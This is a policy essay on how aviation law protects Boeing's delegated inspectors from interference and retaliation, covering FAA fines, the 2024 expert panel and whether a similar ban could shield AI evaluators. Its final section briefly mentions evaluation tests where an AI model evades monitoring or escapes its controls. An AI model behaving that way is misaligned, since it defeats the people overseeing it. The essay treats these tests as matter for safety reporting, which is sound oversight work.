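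The disclosure duty would probably have changed the history of the 737 MAX the most. A manufacturer must disclose how a system works and how it can fail if the system can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. MCAS could do this, so Boeing would have had to describe it fully to the FAA even if every engineer in the company had thought it harmless. A manufacturer must also disclose any failure that it expects or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic, which should cover a test like the one in 2012. This part of the duty is weaker because it depends on what the company concludes, and Boeing's engineers had already persuaded themselves that repeated activation of MCAS was not a safety issue.

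Direct access would probably have changed less. A delegated employee may now call the FAA without asking anyone at Boeing, but the Act does not require her to pass on every concern. The committee did not report that anyone had told the four employees who knew of the ten-second result not to mention it. They may have thought that reporting it was someone else's job, or that colleagues had dealt with it.

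The Act's penalties vary widely. A company that knowingly breaches the disclosure duty can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A supervisor who interferes with a delegated employee can be fined under a general clause of aviation law, which caps the fine for most individuals at $1,100 per violation before adjustment for inflation. Another clause allows up to $10,000 for many safety violations, but even that would be a small risk for a senior manager whose bonus depends on deliveries, and the embarrassment of a federal case may deter them more than the fine.

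### Interference and retaliation

The Act's definition of interference, which FindLaw reproduces, covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the employee improperly. It also covers other duties or activities that conflict with her work for the FAA.

Retaliation comes after someone has reported a problem, but interference can come while she is still deciding whether there is one. A manager who tells an inspector that she will regret failing an aircraft has interfered, and if she fails it anyway and he cuts her pay, he has also retaliated. The 2020 Act also extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers, so she could complain to the Department of Labor about the pay cut.

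If instead the threat works and she approves the aircraft, she has reported nothing and suffered no punishment, so a law against retaliation gives her no grounds for a complaint. But whoever threatened her has still broken the ban on interference, and this is the best reason to have both laws.

The part about conflicting duties is useful because it applies even when no one behaves badly. Giving an inspector so much other work that she cannot finish her checks could count as interference. This matches the survey, in which employees complained of workload and divided loyalties. The part about statements is much narrower. A manager who politely mentions the delivery date every morning may put great pressure on an inspector without being blatant or egregious.

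The ban also applies only to supervisors, as the text in CounselStack's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* shows. A colleague of equal rank who berates an inspector does not personally break it. An older FAA regulation partly fills this gap by making the company responsible for protecting delegated employees from any interference.

### How the FAA has enforced independence

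The FAA was already penalising pressure on delegated employees before the Act. In 2015 Boeing settled a group of safety cases by agreeing to pay $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. It also agreed that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would not advocate for the company. In August 2020 the FAA proposed two further penalties totalling about $1.25 million. It alleged that some delegated employees had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that other managers had put undue pressure on them between September 2018 and May 2019. Part of that period fell between the two crashes. In February 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle both cases, and $5.4 million for breaking the 2015 agreement.

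On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a delegated employee had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressured them to approve it anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Companies can contest proposed fines or settle them for less, and Boeing had 30 days to respond. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boeing was reviewing the proposal and that it pointed to the safety and quality plan it had introduced the year before.

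Besides the pressure on the delegated employee, the fine covers hundreds of quality violations that the FAA found at two factories, and an allegation that Boeing presented two aircraft for certification that were unfit to fly. Some of the violations related to the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA did not say how much of the fine was for the pressure. The whole fine equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, although the agency said it had used its maximum legal authority.

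The case is also weak evidence that the 2020 ban works. The FAA's announcement does not cite the ban or describe the person who applied the pressure as a supervisor, and the fines are against Boeing, not that person. The agency may have relied on its older regulation. The case does suggest that delivery schedules were still putting pressure on delegated employees three years after Congress passed the ban.

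The FAA can also take back the work it delegates, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. It could do this only because it had inspectors of its own. In late September 2025, about two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, in alternate weeks. If the FAA returned work to Boeing's inspectors so soon after proposing to penalise the company for pressuring them, it must have been confident that conditions had improved, or short of staff, or both.

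### What employees told the 2024 panel

The 2020 Act also required a panel of outside experts to examine safety culture at companies with delegated units. The panel spent a year interviewing Boeing's employees and executives. The FAA published the panel's report, which contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations, in February 2024. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who check Boeing's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. The panel also found that confusion about the company's safety programmes might discourage reporting, according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage people to speak but had more to do.

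A summary in pslhub's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) explains that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated unit, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still punish delegated employees through their pay or the rankings that decided who would be laid off first. Managers can do either without making a threat. For example, a manager can lower an employee's ranking slightly months after a dispute, and the employee will struggle to prove why.

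Rosenblatt reported in *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* that employees were not only afraid to speak up but also doubted that their suggestions would lead to changes. A prompt written answer, of the kind the EPA expects from chemical companies, might reduce that doubt, which a ban on interference cannot do.

The panel's findings come from interviews and documents, so they do not measure how common the fear was and cannot be compared directly with the 2016 survey. They are still good evidence that the problem persisted for several years after the Act. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), in September 2024 the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

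### Could a similar ban protect AI evaluators?

The largest difference between the two industries is how much legal force a safety finding has. Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate, so a manager who wants to meet a schedule has to change an inspector's mind or bypass her. An AI company in the United States can usually launch a model whatever its evaluators conclude, so a manager who dislikes a finding can ignore it and has no need to threaten anyone.

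A ban on interference would therefore achieve little unless a law also gave the evaluator's findings a formal role, though not necessarily a veto. For example, a law could require the company to send the regulator a statement before each launch, signed by a named evaluator, that lists any test in which the model evaded monitoring or escaped its controls. Managers would then have a reason to press her for a statement that lists no such tests, and the ban would prohibit that pressure.

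The law would also have to identify whom it protects more clearly than SB 53 does. Aviation law is fairly clear because the FAA approves delegated employees individually. An AI company could likewise register its evaluators, including contractors, with the regulator. The register would be small enough to manage, but it would leave out everyone else who notices a danger. Pierson would not have been on it, and the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring might not have been either. People not on the register would still need ordinary whistleblower protection and a way to reach the board.

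A regulator would need staff who can judge, for example, whether a manager who says that three failures in twenty runs prove nothing is making a fair statistical point or an excuse. The FAA has one engineer for about every 60 delegated employees. At that ratio, one government engineer would oversee a developer's 60 registered evaluators, and one is probably too few.

Technical staff also need protection from their own managers. The House committee found that senior FAA officials had overruled the agency's experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a February 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% cited fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them. An AI regulator that rejects its experts' advice should have to record its reasons in writing.

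The hardest task is separating pressure from ordinary supervision. Managers have to set deadlines, assign work and question findings, since evaluators make mistakes. The table shows one possible way to distinguish the two at the invented company.

| Ordinary supervision | Interference |
|---|---|
| Asking for more runs while the first report goes to the board | Holding the report back until the extra runs are finished |
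| Disputing the rating in a signed note | Telling the evaluator to change "severe" to "moderate" |
| Telling her the launch date | Telling her that people who hold up launches do not get promoted |
| Giving her a new project once the tests are finished | Giving her so much product work that she cannot finish them |

The aviation definition would cover the last example of interference and perhaps the remark about promotion. It would probably miss the other two, because a manager can hold back a report or ask for a softer rating without being blatant or egregious. An AI law should therefore also ban any attempt to delay a finding, or to change it except through open technical argument. The team lead in the invented case would have broken that rule, even though he was never rude to the evaluator and may have believed she needed more data.

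Under a broader ban, managers who fear a fine may stop questioning evaluators at all, and weak findings would then go to the board unchallenged. The law could reduce this risk by stating that writing down objections and sending them on with the original report is not in itself interference. It should also require that someone with no stake in the launch decide evaluators' pay and rankings, since the Boeing panel found that a reorganisation had left both available as means of punishment.
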